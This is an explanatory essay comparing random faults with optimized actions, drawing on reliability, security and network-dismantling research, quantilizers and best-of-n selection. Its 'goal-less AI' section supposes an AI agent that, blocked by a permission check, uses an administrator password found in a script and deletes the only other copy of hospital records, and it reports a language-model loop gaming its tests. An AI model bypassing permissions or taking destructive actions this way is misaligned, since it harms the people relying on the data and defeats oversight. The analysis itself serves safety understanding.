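# Random errors and optimized actions: which finds a system's weakest points, and where a goal-less AI falls

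## What is the difference between a random error and an optimized action?

A random error is a fault whose place and time do not depend on the damage it will do, such as a worn-out disk, a mistyped setting, or a cable cut by a digger. An optimized action is one that someone or something has chosen from many possible actions because of its expected effect. Reliability engineers mostly plan for random errors, while security engineers plan for people who choose where to strike. The distinction also matters for AI safety, because a capable AI system can choose its actions with some care and still cause damage that nobody intended.

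A hospital's computer network might keep patient records on a bank of disks, carry X-ray images to the operating theatre through a server, and copy everything to a backup each night. One night a disk fails. Which disk fails depends on age, heat and luck. A spare takes over, and a technician replaces the failed disk on Monday. A month later an intruder gets in with a stolen password, spends two weeks reading, and learns that a single administrator account controls both the records and the backups. The intruder wipes the backups, then locks the records.

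The administrator account is a weak point, meaning a component, input or combination of faults whose failure does far more damage than a typical one. The server that carries a hospital's X-ray images may be another. In May 2017, several British hospitals shut down their networks to contain the WannaCry malware, which had infected some of their machines. X-ray images now travelled through a server in a distant town, and the hospitals had standby generators but no standby network, so they had to close their emergency departments.

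*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the terms engineers use for the steps between a cause and its harm. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the presumed cause of the error. (Strictly, a "random error" is therefore a random fault, but everyday usage doesn't separate the two.) Many errors never become failures, because a spare copy takes over or something overwrites the bad data before anyone needs it. An external fault causes harm only where an internal fault, called a vulnerability, allows it to. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion to a burst of radiation entering where shielding is missing. An accident and an attack can cause harm through the same vulnerability, but they differ in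 how they reach it.

Let L(a) be the loss caused by a strike at place a. A random error draws a from a distribution that does not depend on L. Old disks may fail more often than new ones, but no disk fails more often because its loss would hurt more. An optimized action is chosen by selection. A person or process gives each option a score S(a), which estimates how well it would serve some purpose, and takes the option with the best score, or at least a good one. When S tends to rise with L, selection finds weak points.

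Attacks can still be modeled with probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, think people mistake the nature of the uncertainty when they say that security failures can't be modeled this way because they are deliberate. They think people earlier made the same mistake about software failures, which were said to be "systematic". A hospital manager can estimate the chance that an intruder will try the administrator account next month. But the intrusion isn't a random error, because that chance rises with the value of the account.

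### Selection without malice, and malice without selection

An adversary is an agent that chooses actions to do damage and adapts to the defences. For an adversary, S is roughly L. But S can be entirely different from L and still lead to the same weak points.

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) describes a good example, in which criminals robbed one of Britain's largest banks. The bank wanted its cash machines to keep working at night, when the mainframe was busy with other jobs, so it stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, where the machine could check it without calling the mainframe. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number on the same strip. A man with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number on his own card with somebody else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. He didn't need to want to harm the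 bank, because his goal was cash and all the cash he gained was somebody else's loss.

Hired testers are even further from malice, but they look for the same holes as a thief, in order to report them, so the search depends little on the motive. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems*, a computer-science textbook, defines "adversary" more widely than the usage above, as anyone who intentionally breaks into systems, including people whom an organisation pays to test its own defences. Malice can also occur without selection. The textbook lists firing a bullet into a computer as one way to deny people the use of it. Somebody who shoots blindly into a room full of servers wants to do damage, but does about as much as a random error of the same size would.

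Older classifications still sort by intent. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) noted that intent can enter both when a fault gets into the system and when something triggers it, which gives four combinations. A programmer's mistake that an ordinary user triggers by chance is accidental at both points, while one that an attacker exploits is accidental only at the first. A designer may also leave out a protection on purpose to save computing time, and an innocent user may later trigger the resulting fault. A Trojan horse (harmful code hidden in a useful program) can be intentional at both points. By their account, reliability theory mainly studies faults that are accidental at both points, while security covers all deliberate exploits and all maliciously planted faults, with no rigid line between the two fields. The scheme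 is useful, but it has no category for a process that selects without intending harm.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Reliability engineers treat faults as events with rates. They ask how many failures to expect per thousand hours, or how likely a machine is to complete a mission without one, and they add spare components to make the system safer. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) describes the classic arrangement, in which several components do the same computation and a majority vote decides the result. Suppose each of three computers gives a wrong answer once in a thousand runs. If their faults are independent, two or more of them will be wrong together about three times in a million runs. Rushby considers independence a reasonable assumption for physical faults in hardware but a doubtful one for design mistakes, since experiments have found that separately written versions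 of a program tend to fail together. If all three computers share a design flaw that a certain input triggers once in a thousand runs, the vote is also wrong once in a thousand runs, and the two extra machines don't help. Someone who finds that input and sends it deliberately can make the vote wrong every time.

Security engineering starts from that last case. Anderson and Needham called the ordinary unlucky machine Murphy's computer, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. They called a network in an opponent's hands Satan's computer, because its answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Their evidence was a set of protocols, which are exchanges of messages by which two parties establish who they are. Most protocols are only two to five messages long, yet they are hard to get right.

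Needham himself had proposed one of them with Michael Schroeder in 1978. Alice sends Bob a fresh random number and her name, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob returns the number with one of his own, encrypted for Alice. Alice sends Bob's number back, encrypted for Bob, and each has now shown the other that they can decrypt the messages meant for them. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found a flaw. Suppose Alice starts a legitimate exchange with Charlie. Charlie decrypts her first message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on, so Bob thinks it came directly from Alice. Bob's reply is encrypted for Alice, so Charlie can't read it, but he can forward it to her. Alice thinks the reply is Charlie's, decrypts it and sends Bob's number to Charlie, who relays it to Bob. Bob now thinks Charlie is Alice. Anderson and Needham compare the trick to playing two grandmasters by post and copying each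 one's moves to the other.

The flaw had been there for seventeen years, and a protocol that Denning and Sacco published in 1981 had contained a similar one for more than a decade. Line noise has essentially no chance of producing that relay of six well-formed messages, so years of trouble-free service would have been no evidence that the flaw was absent. The repair was to put the parties' names inside the messages.

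Attackers don't usually need this much ingenuity, and a modest search is often enough. In the surveys of banks and utility meters that Anderson and Needham cite, the great majority of real security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design or management. One prepayment electricity meter protected the value on a customer's token but not the tariff code, so a forger could set a price of a fraction of a cent per unit and keep the meter running almost forever.

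Reliability and security engineers also measure exposure (the number of occasions on which an error could strike) differently. Littlewood and colleagues noted that a system can run forever without a security breach if nobody attacks it, so hours of operation are a poor measure of its exposure. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort, which includes money, time and skill, and replacing the reliability engineer's mean time to the next failure with the mean effort to the next breach. A bribe, for example, works or fails in a moment, and its chance of success depends on its size.

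"Understanding Adversaries", by Adkins, Huska and Barnason in Google's 2020 handbook *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, compares an accident with an attack. In March 2012 a cat damaged a power supply outside a Belgian datacentre. The failure cascaded through the building's own wiring and ended in corrupted data, which shows that even a small accident can spread. In 1986 a small accounting discrepancy at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory led the administrator Clifford Stoll into a ten-month hunt for somebody who was stealing government secrets. Adkins and colleagues describe this second kind of opponent as human, with actions "calculated to affect the target system in an undesirable way".

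A designer has a harder task than a calculating opponent. LibreTexts pictures a system as a map of states connected by paths, with one state marked "Bad". The designer has to find and block every path to that state, while the adversary needs only one. Failures that help an adversary are also harder to detect in testing. If Alice should be able to read a file and can't, she complains, but an intruder who can read it has no reason to report it.

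### Less damaging in what sense?

Whether accidents do less damage than attacks depends on whether we measure the damage per event, the total over a year, or the worst that could happen. Suppose the hospital has 200 accidental faults a year at an average cost of £2,000 each, and one serious intrusion every five years at a cost of £1 million. The intrusion costs 500 times as much as the average fault, but over an average year the accidents cost twice as much as the intrusions, £400,000 compared with £200,000. The worst case might be losing the records and every backup, at a cost of £20 million. Either an intruder using an account with enough access or a fire in the room where they were all stored could cause that loss.

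Engineers have separate words for how severe harm is and how likely it is, though they don't always distinguish the two. In the safety engineering that Rushby surveys, the severity of a hazard is the worst damage that could result from it, danger is the probability that the hazard leads to an accident, and risk combines the two. Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than its users can accept.

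The yearly total is much harder to estimate for attacks than for accidents. A record of past faults is enough for disks. Littlewood and colleagues explain that estimating the total for attacks requires knowing both how breaches depend on effort and how much effort attackers will spend over the year. They set the second problem aside, partly because that information is hard to obtain.

If an accident and an attack each knock out the same number of components, and chance could pick any set of them, the worst possible damage is the same for both, because chance could hit the set that the best-informed attacker would choose. Only the probability differs, since a network of 100 nodes has about 17 trillion different sets of ten that chance could pick. Trajanovski, Martín-Hernández and colleagues (2013), in *Robustness envelopes of networks*, complain that studies of random failure usually report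 the average, which doesn't show how badly a network can degrade "purely by chance". They computed the whole spread of outcomes. Finding the exact worst set is computationally intractable for large networks, so they used targeted attacks to estimate how bad a random failure could be.

### Where a goal-less AI fits

A goal-less AI is a capable AI that carries out the task it is given and has no lasting aim of its own. Suppose the hospital lets such a system run commands on its network and asks it to fix the nightly backup, which has been failing for lack of space. The system deletes temporary files, but that doesn't free enough space. It tries to delete old images, but a permission check stops it. It then comes across the administrator's password in a maintenance script, logs in with it and clears the largest volume available, which happens to hold the only other copy of the records.

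Nobody in this story wanted to cause damage, but the volume was not chosen at random. The score S was free space, and large volumes, which hold most of the data, score well on it. This is task-driven search, which tries one route after another to finish a job, without aiming to cause damage. The administrator account opens everything, which is why it attracted the intruder and why it came up in this search too.

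The nearest standard category is the deliberate, nonmalicious fault described by Avižienis and colleagues. It covers a human operator who acts to get past an unforeseen situation, or who breaks a procedure without realising what may follow. They add that people usually count such bad decisions as accidents if there was no malice. The lost volume is therefore an accident, like the failed disk, when we classify faults by intent, but it is much closer to the intruder when we classify them by how the action was selected.

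Neither reliability engineers nor security engineers have tools that quite fit the goal-less system. A reliability engineer wants independent faults that occur at a stable rate, but each of the system's attempts depends on which earlier ones failed, and a second copy of the same AI model, set to check the first, may well settle on the same route. A security engineer would begin with motives. Adkins and colleagues trace every security attack back to a motivated person and call adversaries human "at least for the time being", though their chapter describes a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which programs found and exploited software flaws without human control. The goal-less system has no such motive to profile. On the textbook's map of states, it searches for any path to "task finished" and stops when it gets there. How much harm it does depends on how many of the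 short paths run through "Bad".

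## What decides how much more damage a search can do than chance?

A search does the most damage relative to chance when the possible losses are very uneven. Suppose that losing component i of a system causes a loss L(i). A random error that is equally likely to strike any component causes an expected loss equal to the average of L. An attacker with an ideal search knows every L(i) and strikes the worst component, causing the maximum loss. The damage gap is the maximum divided by the average.

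Suppose a system has 1,000 components. Losing any one of 990 does 1 unit of damage, and losing any one of the other 10 does 1,000. The total is 10,990, so a random error does 10.99 units of damage on average. An attack does 1,000, so the gap, as a ratio, is about 91. If the same total were spread evenly, losing any component would do 10.99 units of damage. A random error would do as much damage on average as before, but an equally clever attacker could do no more than that, so the gap would be 1.

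The gap also equals the number of components multiplied by the worst component's share of the total loss, so here it must be between 1 and 1,000. It measures how much of the possible loss is concentrated in a few weak points, not how safe the system is. If 100 of the components caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the gap would fall to about 10, but only because the average accident would do nine times as much damage, while the attacker would do as much as before.

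In *Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) use random removals to estimate the expected damage to a network and optimised removals to bound the worst case. They call the gap between the two "the quantity of interest", and found it was widest in networks with a few highly connected hubs. In *A Dual Topological Pipeline for Imperial Network Analysis*, Bernal-Alvarado, Delepine and Pinedo Guadarrama (2026) count how many random removals do as much damage as one targeted removal. They report 1.09 for the western Roman Empire and more than 4 for the Aztec Empire, whose provinces all paid tribute to one capital.

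### How many accidents match one attack?

One accident is usually no match for one attack in the uneven system, but accidents may be far more numerous. Let q be the share of components that are weak points. A random error misses them all with probability 1 − q, and n independent errors all miss with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one hits is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.01, the chance of hitting a weak point at least once is about 10% after 10 errors, 50% after 69, 63% after 100 and more than 99.99% after 1,000. A hundred errors hit one weak point on average, but some runs of a hundred hit two or three and others hit none. The formula assumes that errors don't influence one another, but real faults often do.

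The damage gap is also the number of random errors that together do as much damage as one ideal attack. In the example that number is about 91, so random errors do more damage in total wherever there are more than about 91 of them per attack. In the same way, the hospital's many small faults did more damage in total than its rare intrusions.

Rare weak points are hard to find in testing but likely to show up in use, because exposure adds up across every copy of a system. *Testing System Intelligence* (2023) argues that random testing can't in practice guarantee very low failure rates, such as fewer than one failure in 100 million hours. At that rate, a single machine would have to run for nearly 8,000 years to have an even chance of failing. A million machines in service would reach the same odds of one failure among them in about three days.

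### When two components must fail together

Engineers add spares so that no single fault is fatal. Suppose a system with 1,000 components now collapses only if certain pairs of them fail together. There are 499,500 possible pairs. If 5 of them are fatal, a random double fault hits one about once in 100,000 times, and it takes about 69,000 double faults to have an even chance of collapse. That is a thousand times as many faults as in the single-fault example. If the system collapsed only when certain sets of three components failed together, and 5 of those sets were fatal, it would take about 23 million triple faults to have an even chance of collapse.

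An attacker who knows a fatal pair needs to disable only two components instead of one, so redundancy protects much better against independent accidents than against such an attacker. But the attacker must first learn which pair is fatal, and searching for it can take little effort or a prohibitive amount.

### Keeping the worst of many random draws

The crudest search draws components at random. Suppose somebody has a simulator of the original system but doesn't know where its ten weak components are. They draw 100 components at random, simulate the loss of each, and strike only the one whose loss does the most damage. Because the simulated results determine the target, the strike does 634 in damage on average, 58 times as much as a random error.

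| Random draws, worst one kept | Chance of finding a weak component | Average loss from the one strike | Multiple of a random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 97 | 9 |
| 100 | 63% | 634 | 58 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1,000 | 91 |

The chances in the table come from the exposure formula. A hundred accidents are as likely to include a weak component as a hundred simulated draws, but all hundred accidents happen to the system. The searcher simulates its draws without harming the system, then carries out only one.

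Engineers use the same procedure, called best-of-n sampling, to get better answers from a language model. They draw n answers, score each one and keep the best. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the kept answer beats a fresh random draw at most n/(n+1) of the time, because the fresh draw is as likely as any of the others to be the best of the n+1. The paper also corrects a formula that earlier papers had used for the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the kept answers and the model's ordinary ones. It shows that the formula, log n − (n−1)/n, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n gets, while the formula grows without limit. Similarly, going from 1,000 draws to a million in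 the table would add almost nothing, because no component accounts for more than 1,000 in damage.

A process that keeps the best candidates can also exploit weaknesses that nobody asked it to find. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model proposed programs for graphics processors, and a loop kept a new program only if it scored better than the current one on a fixed set of test configurations. When the experimenters ran the winners on a configuration not used in the search, 30% of the wins didn't carry over, because those programs had exploited features of the particular test. The paper attributes this to selection pressure alone, without any intent.

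### Selection measured in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring selection in bits. He ranks all the possible outcomes by preference and finds the share that are at least as good as the one achieved. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that share, so each extra bit halves the share. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), getting the second-best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. For someone who wants to cause damage, picking from the worst 1% of components takes about 6.6 bits, and picking one of the five fatal pairs takes about 16.6.

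Bits measure how outcomes rank but ignore how much they differ, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats as a weakness. If losing any of the worst ten components does 11 units of damage and losing any other does 10, picking from the worst 1% still takes 6.6 bits but does almost no more damage than picking at random. Bits also ignore effort. A commenter on the same post imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first counts for vastly more bits, though both are equally easy to press. For an intruder, the hospital's administrator password is rather like the first button, since typing it takes no more work than typing any other password.

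Even so, the number of bits limits how much more damage a selected action can do on average. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an AI design called a quantilizer, which ranks actions by how useful they seem and picks at random from the top few per cent instead of taking the best. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) explains that picking from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much damage, on average, as picking from the whole range of ordinary actions, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) gives the reason. Picking from the top fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so if no loss is negative, the expected loss can't rise by more than that factor either. Since b bits of selection correspond to q = 1/2^b,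 they can multiply the expected loss by at most 2^b.

In the 1,000-component example, the largest possible gap for the worst 1% is 100, and the actual gap is 91. It is lower only because the 990 ordinary components also do some damage when they fail.

The ceiling applies whatever the selector's goal is, but how close the damage comes to it depends on how well the selector's score S tracks the loss L. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a large heap of apples with a single rotten one, where a random pick is very likely safe. Suppose the heap holds 1,000 apples and you pick at random from the ten shiniest. The risk is still 1 in 1,000 if shine has nothing to do with rot, but it rises to 1 in 10, the full factor of 100, if the rotten apple is among those ten.

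This reassurance is weaker for long tasks because the ceiling applies to each choice separately. Ten choices in a row, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as by chance. MIRI also notes that standard quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that the guarantee depends strongly on which actions count as ordinary.

### When does more searching pay?

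If losses follow a bell curve, a long search finds a worst loss only slightly larger than a short one does. The largest of N draws from a normal distribution grows only as the square root of log N, as *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out, while with a heavy enough tail it grows much faster. Suppose repair bills follow a bell curve with an average of £1,000 and a standard deviation of £200. The worst of 100 bills will be about £1,500, and the worst of 10,000 only about £1,770. Now suppose the losses have a heavy tail, so that a loss ten times as large is only a hundred times rarer. A hundred times as many draws will then find a worst loss about ten times as large. Concentration of losses therefore widens the gap between the damage done by search and by chance, and also increases the benefit of searching longer.

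How long a search takes depends mostly on whether the searcher can tell when a guess is partly right. Rudy Arthur's *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) considers a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters. Someone who guesses a whole combination every second would need about 10^25 years to open it. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the lock opens in about ten minutes, even if the letters must be found in order. With L positions and a chance p of a match at each, blind guessing takes about 1/p^L tries, while a search that keeps its matches takes about L/p. This advantage disappears if the searcher keeps losing earlier matches.

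Fatal pairs work the same way. If losing one member already causes visible strain, such as a slower response, a searcher can test the 1,000 components one at a time, pick one that shows strain, and try it with each of the other 999. That takes fewer than 2,000 tests. Without such hints, a searcher can fail a large group of components at once in a simulator, check whether the system collapses, and then narrow the group down. *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests* (2019) compares two methods that test groups of components in a power-system case study. When they succeed, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of components. Identifying a fatal pair takes 16.6 bits, and a yes-or-no test yields at most one, so the searcher would need about seventeen tests even if none were wasted, which is still far fewer than 69,000.

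### What the model leaves out

Real searches take time and effort and are prone to error, so the damage gap is an upper limit on what an attacker gains from one strike. In software testing, for example, a systematic test has to analyse the program first, while a random test doesn't. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2014) shows that if analysis time grows with program size, random testing is generally more efficient for programs above a certain size. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the tester wants 90% confidence, a systematic test that takes more than 41 milliseconds is slower overall.

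Mistakes in choosing targets can erase a search's advantage over chance. Attackers of large networks can't compute the exact worst set of nodes to remove, so they use shortcuts. Hu and colleagues tested a well-known one that favours nodes with well-connected neighbours. On one kind of network, it had to remove 92% of the nodes to break the network up, compared with 89% for random removal. Its removals were concentrated in the densest part of the network, which left a large periphery intact.

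An attacker who has to probe the real system instead of a simulator also risks detection. Inspecting the 1,000 components one at a time, the attacker needs about 90 inspections, on average, to find a weak one. If each inspection has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, the exposure formula gives the attacker about a 1% chance of making 90 without an alarm.

Repair is the main protection against accidents that need two faults, because how long each fault lasts matters more here than the number of double faults. Suppose each of the 1,000 components fails about once every five years, and technicians fix every fault within a day. A second component then fails while another is down about 110 times a year, and it takes roughly 630 years for the chance of hitting one of the five fatal pairs to reach 50%. If repairs take an hour, it takes about 15,000 years. If nobody notices the faults and they go unrepaired,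 it takes little more than two years, by which time about 360 components are down. (This assumes that the five pairs share no components.)

Defenders also react to what they know about the losses, and this helps them more against a search than against chance. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) uses data on expected property losses in ten cities, which are highly uneven. It compares a single attack on the most valuable undefended city with one on a random city. Averaged over defences of one to ten cities, the benefit of defending was 53% against the deliberate attacker and less than 9% against the random one. A random strike on one of the ten cities destroys only a tenth of the total value on average, so a defence can save little. In the 1,000-component example, protecting the ten weak components so that the loss of any one does only 1 unit of damage cuts the average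 accident from 10.99 to 1 and the worst attack from 1,000 to 1.

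## How much more do targeted removals damage networks and power grids?

Networks offer some of the clearest measurements of how much more damage a search for targets does than chance, because a computer can take the same network apart twice, once at random and once in a chosen order. A network is a set of nodes joined by links, such as routers joined by cables or substations joined by power lines. A node's degree is its number of links. The largest connected component is the biggest group of nodes that can all reach one another along surviving links. When it has shrunk to a small share of its original size, the network has broken up.

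The damage gap compares the losses from two strikes of the same size. Researchers who take networks apart often choose a level of damage instead, such as shrinking the largest component to a tenth of the network, and count how many nodes they must remove to reach it.

### Networks with hubs

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two networks that each had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the even network, every pair of nodes was equally likely to be linked, so most nodes had close to the average of four links. The other network grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. Most of its nodes therefore had few links, while a handful, the hubs, had a great many. In a smaller pair of networks with 130 nodes each, the five best-connected nodes linked directly to 27% of all nodes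 in the even network and to more than 60% in the one with hubs.

They measured damage by path length, which is the number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, averaged over all pairs. In the network with hubs, losing a random 5% of the nodes left the path length unchanged, while removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. In the even network, the path length rose steadily as nodes were removed, and it made little difference whether they were targeted or chosen at random.

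In a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each representing a whole network under one operator, randomly removing 2.5% of the nodes had no effect on path length. That loss was well above the failure rate of routers at the time, about 0.33%. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the path length, and the map broke into pieces when about 3% had been removed this way. A sample of the web with 325,729 pages broke into pieces when the best-connected 6.7% were removed.

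The model network with hubs broke up when the attack had removed about 18% of its nodes. Random loss only wore it down, one node at a time, and there was barely a sign of a breaking point even at 75%. For the even network, Albert and colleagues give a breaking point of about 28% for both kinds of removal, but for random loss this can't be right. Hu and colleagues set out the standard formula. Follow a random link to the node at its end, count the other links that lead on from there, and call the average b. If a share p of the nodes survives, each link leads on to about pb others that still work, and the network holds together as long as pb is more than 1. Random loss therefore breaks the network once the lost share passes

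1 − 1/b.

In the even network, b is 4, so random loss should break the network only when it reaches 75%. The 28% figure is therefore believable only for the targeted attack.

The same formula shows why hubs protect against accidents. Suppose 99% of the nodes have 3 links each and 1% are hubs with 103, which keeps the average at 4. Far more than 1% of links lead to hubs, so b rises to about 28, and the network survives the random loss of up to 96% of its nodes. If an attacker removes the hubs first, b falls to about 1.5, and losing a third of the remaining nodes at random is then enough to break the network.

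Targeting also helps against networks whose links are spread evenly, though less. Hu and colleagues simulated three types of network with 800 nodes and about eight links per node, and counted the removals needed to shrink the largest component to 1% of the nodes. The last column shows the most effective of the ten methods they tried on each type. A small-world network consists of tightly knit neighbourhoods with a few long shortcuts.

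| Type of network | Random order | Highest degree first | Most effective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hubs | 93.1% | 47.6% | 37.9% |
| Even | 91.7% | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| Small-world | 89.1% | 83.5% | 59.1% |

Removing the nodes with the most links first gains an attacker almost nothing on the small-world network, because the nodes that connect its neighbourhoods don't have noticeably more links than the others. A better method still needs a third fewer removals. In the networks with hubs, the advantage of ranking by degree grew from 27.5 percentage points at 100 nodes to 45.5 at 800, so tests on small networks can understate how effective an attack would be on a large one.

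When all three network types are pooled, networks with more unevenly distributed links are easier to break, with a correlation of −0.95 between unevenness and difficulty. Within a single type, the correlation averages only −0.25. A designer who knows that a network has hubs can estimate roughly how vulnerable it is, but comparing two networks with hubs requires simulating removals on both.

### What happens on real networks

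Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *NETBREAKER*, tested 30 removal methods on 184 real networks and one artificial one. The networks had between 14 and 1.69 million nodes and included roads, airlines, power grids, friendships, food webs and criminal groups. The goal was to shrink the largest connected component to 10% of the nodes.

| Order of removal | Median share of nodes removed | Networks on which the method finished |
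|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 100% |
| Degree, ranked once | 20.0% | 100% |
| Degree, ranked again after each removal | 16.1% | 100% |
| CoreHD | 10.7% | 100% |
| BPD | 10.7% | 98.4% |
| Betweenness, ranked again after each removal | 10.3% | 67.0% |

Each median covers only the networks on which the method finished, so the betweenness median in the last row describes an easier set of problems. Betweenness counts the shortest paths that run through a node, and recounting them after every removal takes so long that the method finished on no network with more than 100,000 nodes. When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods on each network and put failures last, BPD and CoreHD did best.

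Counting each node's links once, which takes no insight, lowers the median from 77.3% to 20.0%, or 86% of the way from random removal to the best-ranked methods. Those methods nearly halve the removals needed compared with counting links once, which is still useful to an attacker. CoreHD, one of these methods, targets loops. It ignores dead ends, repeatedly removes the best-connected node from what is left until no loops remain, cuts up the resulting trees, and then puts back any node that didn't need to be removed. CoreHD and BPD, which also targets loops, typically took less than two seconds per network.

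More elaborate searches did no better. One method has a language model write and improve programs that score the nodes. It typically took 4,676 seconds, finished on 54.6% of the networks, and needed to remove a median of 19.5% of the nodes, about as many as ranking nodes by their number of links. Another method ranks nodes with a neural network trained on simulated epidemics. Its median was 77.1%, almost the same as removing nodes at random. Its score S, which is meant to find nodes that spread a disease widely, evidently has little to do with the loss L that matters here.

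These ratios of four to seven between random and targeted removal are medians over a very mixed collection of networks. On ten of eleven real communication backbones, Hu and colleagues found that one of the better attack methods needed between 53% and 78% as many removals as random removal did. The exception was Pern, where the attack needed only a tenth as many. Pern has 127 nodes and only 129 links, so it is almost a tree, with hardly any alternative routes.

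On the two smallest backbones, removing the best-connected nodes first worked less well than removing nodes at random. On one of them, with 19 nodes, it took 84% of the nodes, compared with 68% for random removal. The target was again 1% of the nodes, which on such a small network means cutting every link. That made the test unusually demanding, but it does show that even the obvious ranking can fail.

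The answer also depends on what counts as success. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2024) note in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* that researchers haven't agreed on how small the largest component must be before a system counts as broken, and have used values from 1% to 80% of the original size. Some researchers look for the fewest removals in total, while others look for as much damage as possible from the start. An attacker who can make only three strikes cares about early damage, so the methods that need the fewest removals in total may not suit that attacker.

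### Where the hubs are, and what they cost to remove

Internet engineers objected to the claim that the Internet has hubs whose loss would break it apart. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005) point out in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* that a list of degrees, the number of links each node has, doesn't show where the well-connected nodes are. They drew four small networks with exactly the same list of degrees. One has its hubs at the centre, where all traffic must pass through them. Another follows the design of Abilene, an American academic network whose backbone joined routers in 11 cities. This network's best-connected routers are at the edge, where they collect traffic from local users, and its core routers each have a few very fast links.

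Engineers have good reasons to build networks the second way. A router can handle only so much data per second, so it can have many slow links or a few fast ones. Long cables are expensive, so companies lay few of them and combine traffic on each one. Doyle and colleagues calculated that the network modelled on Abilene could carry about 576 billion bits per second, while the one with central hubs could carry about 4.9 billion because its hubs became bottlenecks.

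They then deleted the worst-case routers one after another, up to about a fifth of the total, and rerouted the remaining traffic. The network with central hubs was fragile, as Albert and colleagues had predicted. The network modelled on Abilene held up well, and after substantial damage it still carried more traffic than the other did when intact. Losing one of its hubs cut off only some low-bandwidth users at the edge. Its most important routers were in the core and had few links, so an attacker who ranked targets by number of links would have chosen the wrong ones.

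Both are toy networks, and this result concerns routers, while each node in the Internet map from 2000 represented a whole network under one operator. Both results can therefore be correct. But removing one node from that map would mean shutting down all of an operator's equipment, perhaps in dozens of cities, which a single strike could hardly do. The engineers' version is a much more convincing description of what an attacker with a bomb or bolt cutters could do.

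In their 2019 editorial *Lessons from "A first-principles approach to understanding the Internet's router-level topology"*, Alderson, Doyle and Willinger trace the mistake to a reversed inference. If new nodes preferentially connect to well-connected ones, the network will have very uneven degrees and a vulnerable centre. But uneven degrees can arise in many other ways, so they don't prove that the centre is vulnerable. By their count, the publications that made the original claim had been cited more than 10,000 times by 2019.

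According to Doyle and colleagues, the Internet's serious weak points mostly involve parts that keep running but misbehave. Its designers expected parts to stop working, and its protocols route traffic around them whether an accident or an attack disabled them. The protocols offer much less protection against worms and against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. Studies that only remove nodes leave out these attacks, so they probably understate what an adversary can do.

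Most removal studies also assume that every node is equally hard to remove. In practice, a hub is likely to have better guards, thicker walls and more spare equipment. In *Network resilience against intelligent attacks constrained by degree dependent node removal cost*, Annibale, Coolen and Bianconi (2010) gave the attacker fixed total resources and made the amount needed to remove a node rise with its number of links. They measured damage by how well the network could still support a process running on it, such as oscillators keeping one another in step. By this measure, disabling a node with k links does damage proportional to k(k − 1).

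A hub with 100 links then does 825 times as much damage as a node with 4 links. If the price of removing a node rises in proportion to its number of links, the hub costs 25 times as much and is much better value for the attacker. If the price rises with the square of that number, the hub costs 625 times as much and is only slightly better value. If it rises with the cube, the hub costs 15,625 times as much, and the attacker does far more damage by spending the same money on small nodes. Annibale and colleagues found that when the price rises steeply enough, networks with hubs withstand even an optimised attack better than networks whose links are spread evenly. A defender who can make hubs expensive enough to attack can therefore keep the protection they give against accidents without making the network more vulnerable to attack.

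### Power grids don't behave like road maps

A network's loss of service doesn't always match its loss of nodes or connections. *SPARC* (2026) matches Internet exchange points, where separate networks hand traffic to one another, with the substations that might supply them, considering three candidates for each facility. Randomly removing a share f of the substations removes all three of a facility's candidates with probability f³, which reaches one half when f is 79%. In the simulations, cutting power to half of the exchange presence required removing 780 of 984 substations (79.3%) at random, but only 159 (16.2%) when targeting those shared by the most facilities. The exchanges have backup power, so they go offline only if the outage outlasts it.

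This calculation treats each substation as either working or not. In a real grid, when a line fails, the current it carried shifts at once to all the parallel paths, in proportions set by the laws of physics, and may overload a line some distance away. The overloaded line disconnects, its current shifts in turn, and the failure can spread across the grid.

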